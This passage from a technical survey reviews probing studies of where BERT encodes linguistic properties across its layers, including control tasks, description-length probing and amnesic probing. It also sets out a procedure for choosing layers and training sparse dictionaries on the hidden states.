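The tasks also differed in how widely the information was spread across layers. The mixing weights tended to concentrate on a few layers for syntactic tasks, but were close to uniform for relation classification and proto-roles, where scores improved gradually across nearly all layers. Tenney and colleagues could not say whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise. Either way, a dictionary trained on one layer has a better chance of finding features for parts of speech than for relations such as cause and effect.

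The two measures give different absolute depths. For many tasks in BERT-large, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples, which a probe can often guess from shallow statistics. The mixing weights can still be large in later layers because the probe that learns them has access to every layer at once. Suppose layer 3 is enough for nine out of ten examples and the last one needs layer 12. If layer 12 still contains the information for the easy examples, the probe can use it for all ten, and its weight will be large even though most of the gain came much earlier. This fits the observation that the largest weights fell on or just after the highest layers that still improved the score.

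The effect is clear for entity labels. Many could be predicted at layer 1, since a name such as "Paris" can be recognised with little context. This makes their expected layer low. But scores kept improving in the higher layers, perhaps because those layers help with finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a place or an organisation.

This order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. One example from BERT-base begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". With only the lower layers available, the entity probe labelled "toronto" as a place. With more layers, the semantic-role probe labelled it as the thing being "smoked" (defeated), and the entity label then changed to organisation, which is correct because the word refers to a baseball team. In another sentence, "china today" is the name of a television network. The probes first labelled "today" as a common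 noun and a date, then as part of a proper name, and finally changed its semantic role from a time to the one who acts.

In both sentences, information about the wider context appeared before the correct answer to a supposedly simpler question. Tenney and colleagues chose the sentences for their ambiguity, so these examples do not show how often this happens. Most cases need little revision, because 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0.

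### Probing whole sentences

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, tested BERT-base with ten tasks about whole sentences. At each layer, their probe received only the hidden state of the CLS token. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
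| Which word is present | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Main constituents | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Changed word order | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
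| Randomly replaced noun or verb | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT stores surface information in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Their results support the split between surface information and syntax better than the split between syntax and semantics. Both surface tasks peak by layer 4, but the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9 and the semantic ones at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Three of the five "semantic" tasks also test tense or number, which are usually considered part of grammar. Some peaks are barely higher than the layers around them. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to the top, so it would be misleading to say that tense is stored at layer 9.

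Probes for sentence length scored about 91% at layer 12 of an untrained BERT, over 21 points more than at the same layer of the trained one. Random weights preserve sentence length well enough, and pretraining makes it harder to read from the upper layers. For tense, probes scored 18 to 28 points higher on the trained BERT at every layer.

Jawahar and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement, using the hidden state of the masked verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Nouns like "cabinet", which differ in number from the subject, are called attractors. Without attractors, the probe scored 90.9% at layer 1 and 95.7% at layer 8, its best layer. With one attractor, it scored 40.4% at layer 1 and 75.7% at layer 8. With four, it scored 20% at layer 1 and peaked at 48.9% at layer 9. Since a verb can only be singular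 or plural, scores far below 50% suggest that the probe's answers tended to match the attractors. The deeper layers help with long-distance agreement, but with four attractors the probe still does no better than chance.

Another experiment, by Jawahar and colleagues, used labels only for evaluation. They took 3,000 phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, and 500 spans that were not phrases. They combined the hidden states of each span's first and last tokens into one vector and sorted these vectors into ten clusters. They then scored how well the clusters matched the phrase types, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The score fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.19 at layer 12. A probe can find a property that accounts for only a small part of the differences between vectors, but clustering depends on the largest differences. The clustering result may therefore be more relevant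 to methods that learn features without labels.

Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, replaced the ten tasks with 68 measurable features of a sentence, including its length, the share of each part of speech, the depth of its syntax tree and the position of the subject relative to the verb. They used a linear regression model to predict the value of each feature from the CLS vector at each layer of BERT-base, then computed the rank correlation between predicted and true values. Their data consisted of 23,943 grammatically annotated English sentences.

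Many of these features depend on length, because a long sentence will usually have a deep syntax tree. As a baseline, Miaschi and colleagues therefore used the correlation between each feature and sentence length. These are some of their group averages over all layers:

| Group of features | BERT | Length baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary richness | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Parts of speech | 0.68 | 0.27 |
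| Verb inflection | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Order of subject and object | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Tree structure | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| All 68 features | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Tree structure ties for the highest score, but length explains most of that score. The results for parts of speech and verb inflection are better evidence of linguistic information, although their scores are lower.

Scores were generally lower in the last layers. Information about raw text and the distribution of parts of speech declined within about the first three layers, while information about subject and object order, subordinate clauses and verb structure increased in the middle layers. This broadly agrees with the earlier studies. But when Miaschi and colleagues grouped the 68 features by how their scores changed from layer to layer, the groups did not match the traditional levels of linguistic analysis. One group contained sentence length,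 tree depth, and the proportions of determiners and pronouns. An apparent sequence of levels can therefore come from averaging features that behave differently.

Both sentence-level studies used the CLS vector, which pretraining shaped for the next-passage task. A property that becomes hard to read from CLS may still be present in the hidden states of the words. For example, the share of nouns in a sentence could become less readable from CLS even though each noun can still be identified as one from its own vector. These profiles are therefore most useful for extracting features from CLS and are a weaker guide to the other tokens.

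### Syntax trees as distances

A probe for tree depth recovers one number per sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to recover the entire tree. In a dependency tree, each word except the root is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links from it, through "to", "went" and "chef". The tree thus shows that the chef, not the store, was out of food, even though "store" is right next to "was".

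The structural probe multiplies every hidden state by a matrix B and measures squared distance in the new space:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

Training adjusts B, a single matrix used for all sentences, to reduce the average absolute difference between these values and the true tree distances. In the example, the squared distance should be close to 1 for "chef" and "was" and close to 4 for "store" and "was". Squared distances suit trees because if every link were a step of length 1 in a new perpendicular direction, the squared distance between two words would equal the number of links between them.

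To turn the distances back into a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected all the words of a sentence using the set of links with the smallest total distance. They then counted the share of correct links, ignoring direction:

| Method | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 48.9% |
| Context-free word embeddings | 26.8% |
| The same embeddings after a random, untrained network | 59.8% |
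| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The embeddings in the second and third rows come from ELMo, an earlier language model. The 20-point gap between BERT-base and the random network is strong evidence that the probe did not learn to parse by itself. A second probe, trained to make the squared length of a word's vector match the word's depth in the tree, identified the root of the sentence 88.0% of the time at layer 7 of BERT-base.

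Limiting the transformed vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions hardly reduced accuracy, so this probe needs only about a tenth of BERT-base's 768 dimensions to recover syntax. However, the probe does not determine which axes to use within that subspace. If Q is any orthogonal matrix, replacing B with QB leaves BᵀB and all the distances unchanged, which is the rotation problem again. Hewitt and Manning found a subspace that encodes syntax but did not divide it into separate syntactic features.

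Structural probes also work on more recent models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on three sets of controlled sentences. The probes found syntactic links far more accurately than a linear baseline or the untransformed vectors did. But they were more likely to link words that were close together, and they represented deeply nested structures poorly. Their high accuracy on ordinary text may be partly due to its many short links. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found across 32 models that syntactic features from probes did not predict how well the models did on tests of syntax.

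### Newer evidence on the order

Recent studies of BERT mostly support a progression from small structures to large ones. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combined the structural probe with the expected layer to test whether BERT builds a syntax tree from the bottom up. It separated the links inside phrases, such as "a major stir", from those that attach the main parts of a sentence to its root verb. In 50,000 single-clause sentences, the links inside phrases had lower expected layers than those at the root, in both BERT-base and BERT-large. In GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, both kinds of link had similar expected layers, as if they formed in parallel.

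The same study suggests that subject-verb agreement depends partly on when a sentence's main structure forms. BERT-base tended to make errors when the structure formed too early, and BERT-large when it formed too late. BERT-base preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983, so this comparison is based on only 16 and 17 errors.

Other grammatical patterns also become clearest fairly deep in the network, even though syntax is generally most readable in the early layers. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) trained probes to recognise phrases of the form noun-"to"-noun, such as "day to day". Accuracy peaked in the late-middle layers, and the probes were best at rejecting scrambled versions at layer 9.

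Li and Subramani probed a much wider range of models, 25 in total, including BERT, the later encoder DeBERTa-v3, and language models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. They tested for two properties of individual words, inflection (such as plural or past tense) and the lexeme, or base word (such as "walk" for "walked"). For English, linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly every layer. Accuracy on the lexeme started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined with depth, most steeply in the encoders.

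This is consistent with the pipeline order but limits what one can infer from it. Information that becomes readable in early layers can remain readable through the last layer, so inflection has no single location. The inflection result also suggests that the early decline in part-of-speech information that Miaschi and colleagues observed may be specific to the CLS vector, since Li and Subramani took their vectors from the words themselves. The lexeme result is harder to interpret because selectivity was close to zero, meaning that probes learned random labels about as well as real ones. There are also far more lexemes than inflections, which makes lexemes harder to predict.

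Li and Subramani then tested whether the inflection directions were more than a by-product of the probe. They took the difference between the average hidden states of two inflections, such as past tense and the "-ing" form, and added it to the hidden state of "jumped". In most models, this readily changed the probe's prediction to the "-ing" form. DeBERTa-v3 was an exception, with the effect dropping suddenly about three quarters of the way up its layers. The test shows that a few directions control the probe's predictions. It would have been stronger if they had also measured whether the model's own output changed.

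Differences in scale are another reason not to assume that layer numbers from one model apply to another. In BERT, DeBERTa and Llama, the number of dimensions needed to explain most of the variance shrinks gradually with depth. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it drops sharply in the middle layers, where a few coordinates have enormous values. These values reach about 8,000 in the smaller Qwen model, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. If a dictionary were trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, much of the training would go towards fitting those few coordinates.

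In *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) compared layers without training a probe on linguistic labels. Li fitted a Gaussian distribution to each layer's hidden states on ordinary text, then measured how unlikely the tokens of odd sentences were under it. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, grammatical errors generally stood out at earlier layers than semantic ones, and violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer. This supports the view that syntax emerges in earlier layers than semantics, although it shows where errors become detectable rather than where the model stores the corresponding knowledge.

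In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) tested whether the angle between one token's hidden-state vector and each of the other vectors in a text predicts the other vector's length. They call the token a repelling magnet if vectors pointing the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if those vectors tend to be long. They examined 100 paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. In the early layers, repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "was", with correlations as high as 0.8, but the pattern weakened in deeper layers.

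To test causation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging and sentiment analysis, then replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros. Removing repelling magnets in the early layers reduced tagging accuracy from 91% to below 10% but largely spared sentiment analysis. Removing attracting magnets in the late layers had the opposite effect. This contrast may not be due to depth alone, because the two interventions also removed different kinds of tokens. Function words may matter more for grammar than for sentiment at any layer. A cleaner test would remove the same tokens at both depths.

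The newer models thus share one part of the pattern, an early separation of function words from content words. However, *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that semantic signals in language models are not always strongest at the final layer. Neither Li and Subramani nor Liu and colleagues probed for semantic roles or coreference, so their results do not show whether the later steps of the pipeline order hold in models such as Llama and Qwen.

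## How far probing results can guide the choice of a layer

Probing can narrow the choice to a few layers, but it can't identify the one whose features will work best in a classifier. If a probe predicts part of speech best from layer 7, choosing that layer on this basis to train a dictionary and look for part-of-speech features assumes that the accuracy comes from BERT's hidden states and not from the probe's own learning, that BERT uses the information, and that the same layer is best for every tag. Each of these assumptions fails in some cases.

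### When the probe learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced selectivity, the measure that Li and Subramani later used, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They call predicting the random labels a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew each word's random label from the 45 real tags, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can solve this task only by memorising words, because nothing about English predicts the labels.

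They worked with ELMo, which has two layers above its context-free word embeddings. These are their results for layer 1, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it does nearly as well on meaningless labels. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to restrain a probe, did not.

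Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 (97.2%, compared with 96.6% on layer 2) but clearly more selective on layer 2 (31.4, compared with 26.0 on layer 1). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its tag. A dictionary trained on such a layer might contain many features for particular nouns and none for nouns in general, even though a probe could score well by adding up the features for particular nouns.

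*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the way to check a probe's accuracy. The right control depends on what the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control.

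However, low selectivity does not prove that a probe is misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Each random label depends only on the word, and hidden states encode which word they belong to. This undermines the assumption behind control tasks that random labels cannot be present in the hidden states.

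### Counting effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a probe's accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send the tags to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes about 5.5 bits.

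Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the cost of conveying it has to count too. In the online code, Alice sends a small first block of tags without a probe. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K the number of possible labels, and pᵢ the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next block's true labels. If a probe needs few examples, the code is short. A second method, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed for the labels.

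Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table shows the online code in kilobits, and the selectivity that follows from the accuracies:

| ELMo layer | Real tags, accuracy | Random tags, accuracy | Selectivity | Real tags, code | Random tags, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
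| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but their code is much longer because the probe needs far more data to learn them. Layers 1 and 2 have nearly the same accuracy, and which one scores higher depends on the random seed. One seed gave 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2, while another gave 97.38% and 97.48%. The code was shorter for layer 1 with every seed tested.

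With the same probe and data, selectivity is highest at layer 2, but the code is shortest at layer 1. Layer 1 makes words easy to identify, which lowers its selectivity but does not lengthen the code for the real tags. Code length seems the better guide to where a dictionary might find a feature, because a pattern that a probe learns from few examples probably lies along a few prominent directions. But those directions may still stand for individual words. The variational and online codes can also rank layers differently when the layers have similar code lengths. For entity labels, the variational code is shorter at layer 1 (27 kilobits against 30) and the online code is shorter at layer 2 (26 against 27).

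### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a hidden state R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The second term is unknown, but a probe's average cost in bits, written H_q(T | R), can never be lower. This gives

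I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

and a more accurate estimate of the label probabilities brings the right-hand side closer to the truth. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the hidden states encode the tags or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn the task only as far as the hidden states carry the information. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

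In place of random labels, they use a baseline that removes context. A control function c replaces each hidden state with a static embedding of the same word, and the gain from context is

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

The uncertainty about an English part-of-speech tag is 3.61 bits. The static embedding reduces it to 0.39 and multilingual BERT to 0.23, so context contributes only 0.16 bits. The estimated gain from context was positive in five of eleven languages. Discarding context never adds information, so the true gain cannot be negative. The negative estimates therefore show that even the best of 50 trained probes did not extract all the available information. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was positive in all eleven languages and largest in English, at 0.55 bits or 12% of the total uncertainty. Part of speech is thus a poor property for comparing layers, because most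 of the information about it is available before BERT uses any context.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if no two sentences ever give a token the same vector, the vector identifies the sentence and so contains exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does. This argument applies to every layer above the input embedding, so a perfect probe would score the same at each of them. The familiar curve of probe scores across layers, which peaks in the middle, measures how easily a limited probe can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading and ask for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

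The best layer for training a dictionary depends on how easily properties can be extracted from it. A dictionary reconstructs a hidden state by adding up directions, so if only a deep network can extract a property from layer 7, that layer is unlikely to have a direction that represents it. A linear probe with a control is therefore a better guide to features than the strongest probe, although the strongest probe gives the best estimate of the information present.

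### Whether BERT uses what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT-base's hidden states and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. Their removal procedure, iterative nullspace projection, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project the hidden states so that the classifier's directions vanish. For a single direction w of length 1, the new state is h′ = h − (w·h)w, and w·h′ is zero for every token.
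3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until accuracy is within one point of always guessing the commonest label.

Any damage to the hidden states could hurt word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In their results for the final layer, with every word visible to BERT, word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
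|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of information that the model uses. Removing it lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Accuracy recovered fully when the researchers added the true tags back and retrained the prediction step, which suggests that the missing tags caused the loss. By contrast, a probe reads phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not reduce prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the drop in prediction accuracy after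 removal, though six is too few for a strong test.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but this conclusion is less secure. Their procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random did almost as much damage. When they repeated the test with the target word masked, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%.

Coarse part of speech has 12 labels, but it took 22 rounds of removing directions before no linear classifier could predict them. Some of the later directions may only correlate with part of speech, but a dictionary is still unlikely to represent the property with one feature per tag.

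The importance of part of speech also differed greatly between words. When the target word was masked, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. After the removal, BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

The layer results conflict with the pipeline order. With all words visible, a probe could read coarse part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11, where word prediction fell 41 points more than with random removal. With the target masked, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the property accurately only near the top. So the layer where a property is easiest to read can be far from the layer where removing it matters most.

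This does not make layer 11 the right place to look for part-of-speech features. When a word is visible, predicting it mostly means reproducing it, which a text classifier never has to do. The procedure also removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers can restore information removed earlier. After removal at one of the first seven layers, later probes recovered most of their accuracy. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) points out that amnesic methods delete a property without changing its value, so they can't show what BERT would do if a noun's state marked it as a verb. Interventions on individual sparse features can test that more directly.

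### Why a peak is not a location

A peak in part-of-speech probing accuracy averages over tags that behave differently across layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) probed BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and multilingual BERT on Dutch text. Both models roughly followed the pipeline order, and probes with access to all layers gave the largest weights to layers 5 to 9. Among individual tags, function words such as determiners became easier to identify over the first six layers and mostly stayed that way. Nouns were identifiable early, identification of verbs kept improving for longer, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

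These differences come from the difficult cases. Probes on all 13 layers of both models correctly tagged 85% of the test words, and de Vries and colleagues analysed only the 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. On those words, some layers improve on one distinction and get worse on another. A layer could give lower accuracy when probed alone and still raise accuracy when combined with earlier layers. De Vries and colleagues therefore recommend combining layers rather than choosing the one with the best overall score.

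The pipeline order is in dispute. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the experiments of Jawahar et al. and Tenney et al. and found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation. They argued that depth alone is a poor way to describe how BERT organises linguistic information.

Tenney and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They claimed only that the order holds on average, published sentences that depart from it, and supported it with two measures that could have disagreed. That is a reasonable defence of the average order. But their abstract also describes regions of the network as "responsible for" each step, and neither measure can show that a region is responsible for a step, because both depend on what a probe can extract.

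The labels also affect the result. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, probed multilingual BERT for semantic roles on the same sentences annotated under different systems. In "Mary bought a book", Mary is "Arg0" in PropBank, "Agent" in VerbNet and "Buyer" in FrameNet. They found that the choice of system changed which layers the probe relied on, in ways that made linguistic sense. The original pipeline study took its semantic-role labels from PropBank, the closest of the three to syntax, so its finding that semantic roles come soon after syntax may partly reflect that choice.

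Some of the difference could also come from the amount of data per label. The English data had about 24,000 labelled arguments, which averages roughly 4,800 per role for the 5 PropBank roles and 126 per role for the 189 FrameNet roles. Whatever the cause, "the layer for semantic roles" is not well defined until someone has decided which roles to look for.

### A procedure for choosing layers

Knowing exactly where BERT encodes part of speech might not help a text classifier. Klemen, Krsnik and Robnik-Šikonja (2022), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Networks with Morphological Information*, gave BERT-based models automatically predicted part-of-speech tags and features such as gender and tense as extra input. This brought no practical improvement in recognising names or filtering offensive comments, and it improved grammatical parsing only when humans had checked the features. The result shows that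 a property's linguistic importance is a weak reason for building a classifier around it, though grammar may still be relevant to the first two tasks, since BERT may already have encoded the added information.

The evidence supports using probes to draw up a shortlist and the classification task to choose from it. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, but its costs are easy to estimate for BERT-base:

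1. **Probe all the layers with controls.** A single run of BERT provides the hidden states for all 13 layers. Storing them takes about 40 kilobytes per token at standard precision, or 4 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. A linear probe and a control probe at each layer, with five random seeds, make 130 short training runs per property. Online code length needs ten probes in place of one, but their training sets are so small at first that together they contain about as many examples as the full set. The expensive part is the labelled text, and a property without labels has to skip this step.
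2. **Test whether the property matters, if the choice depends on it.** Amnesic probing took 22 rounds of training for coarse part of speech at one layer, plus a control with random directions. It is more informative to measure the damage on the intended classification task than on word prediction.
3. **Extract features from more than one layer.** Layers 4, 8 and 11 would be a sensible starting set, since they lie near the peaks for surface information and syntax and near the layer where removing part of speech did most damage. Three dictionaries cost three times as much to train as one, and people have three times as many features to label. Training a single dictionary on a weighted mixture of layers is cheaper, but then nobody can tell which layer a feature came from.
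4. **Let the classification task decide.** Train the same classifier on the features from each layer, compare the results on validation data, and use the test set only once, for the winner. This costs one extra set of labelled texts and a few cheap training runs. Combining the features of all three layers may raise accuracy, but it triples the number of inputs and is likely to include near-duplicates, which make each decision harder to read. If the layers differ by no more than the random seeds do, the better choice is the layer whose features people can label most reliably.

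## Applying sparse coding to BERT's hidden states

After choosing a layer, a researcher must turn its hidden states into features. BERT's 768 coordinates can serve as features without further computation, but they are usable for a few properties at most. Sparse coding finds many more candidate features, including some that nobody would have thought to probe for.

### What single coordinates represent

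Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, borrowed a technique from image recognition, where researchers study a neuron by constructing the picture that activates it most. Feature textualization constructs an artificial word instead. A neuron here is one of a layer's 768 outputs, measured just before the layer's final normalisation. The procedure has four steps:

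1. Build an input from the CLS token, a random mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the token that marks the end of a text.
2. Run frozen BERT on it and compute how a small change to each weight in the mixture would affect the chosen neuron.
3. Change the weights to raise the neuron's activation, and repeat for 5,000 rounds.
4. Compare the result with BERT's static embeddings of real words.

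If a neuron stood for one word, its artificial word should end up close to that word. For 924 neurons, 77 from each layer, the average cosine similarity between the artificial word and the nearest real word was only 0.124. By comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For one neuron in layer 1, the nearest words were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate".

The artificial words produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the real word that activated each neuron most. Baeumel and colleagues infer that real words account for little of what a neuron encodes. But the artificial words lie in a part of the space that contains no real ones, so BERT never receives such inputs in normal use. A neuron could still separate one group of real words from another at low activations. Each input was also a single word, so the method could not find neurons for phrases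 or grammatical roles. The result is good evidence against naming single neurons after single words, but weaker evidence against other labels. When the researchers optimised one input for a group of neurons, it seemed to come close to a real word once the group had 250 to 450 members.

Some coordinates do specialise. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, compared pairs of sentences. Their model predicts the distance d between two CLS vectors from the properties on which the sentences differ:

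d² = Σ_f w_f δ_f,

where δ_f is 1 if the sentences differ on property f and 0 if they do not. Training sets the weights w_f, none of which may be negative. "He smiles" and "He smiled" differ only in tense, so their predicted squared distance is the weight for tense. "He smiles" and "The boy smiled" also differ in the type of subject, so the model adds the weight for that.

The researchers trained one such model on each layer and a separate one on each coordinate, using 522 sentences of two or three words. They then grouped the coordinates that depended on the same properties. In layer 5, four groups each had one dominant property: whether the sentence is a question, the type of subject, whether the subject is animate, and tense. A fifth group held the remaining coordinates. Layers 1 to 3 had two specialised groups each, and layer 4 had three. According to the paper's main text, the layers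 above the fifth show no disentanglement, although a chart in the appendix shows one group specialised in questions in each of them.

Arbitrary axes would be unlikely to produce such groups, so BERT's coordinates are probably not entirely arbitrary. But the finding covers four properties in one layer, and the sentences came from simple templates. A coordinate that depends only on tense in sentences like "I play" may also vary with the topic of a film review. Even on the template sentences, the best 10 to 100 coordinates together predicted distances better than any single one did.

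### What changes from static embeddings

Sparse coding had produced better features than the raw coordinates of word2vec and GloVe, but BERT produces many more vectors to fit. SPINE was trained on 15,000 word vectors, whereas a million tokens of text yield 12 million hidden states from the 12 layers of BERT-base.

These vectors are also unevenly distributed across words. SPINE's training data included each word once, but running text repeats common words, especially "the", far more often than rare ones. A dictionary that minimises average reconstruction error will therefore fit common words at the expense of rarer ones unless training gives the common words less weight.

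Since a feature's meaning now depends on context, researchers also have to read its top words in their sentences.

The 12 hidden states of a token are closely related because each layer has skip connections, which add the layer's input to the output of its computations. Apart from normalisation, the hidden state at layer 8 is therefore the input embedding plus the changes made by eight layers. A direction that appears at layer 2 can still be present at layer 8, so it is reasonable to look for features that several layers share.

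### One dictionary for all layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, trained a single dictionary on the hidden states of all 12 layers of BERT-base. They model each hidden state x as

x = Φα + ε,

where the columns of Φ are the directions, α holds the feature activations, none of them negative, and ε is a small error. For a given dictionary, they choose the activations that minimise

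½‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁,

with λ = 0.27. This is the objective that Faruqui and colleagues had used on word vectors, apart from a constant and the ban on negative activations. Yun and colleagues minimised it with an algorithm called FISTA, which improves the activations in repeated rounds:

1. Start with every activation at zero, so that the error is the whole hidden state.
2. Compare the error with every direction in the dictionary. Raise the activations of directions that point the same way as the error and lower those that point the opposite way.
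3. Subtract a small constant from every activation and replace negative results with zero.
4. Move the activations a little further along the path they have just taken, which speeds up convergence, then compute the new error and return to step 2.

The repetition keeps similar directions from both accounting for the same part of the hidden state. Once one direction has accounted for a part, that part is no longer in the error.

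Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds to find the activations for each hidden state, although 300 are usually enough. They then held the activations fixed, moved the dictionary one step towards a better reconstruction, and went on to the next batch. They limited each direction's length to 1 so that training could not reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. They also gave frequent words less weight. Training took 200,000 steps of 200 hidden states each, for a total of 40 million hidden states, and lasted about two days on one consumer graphics card.

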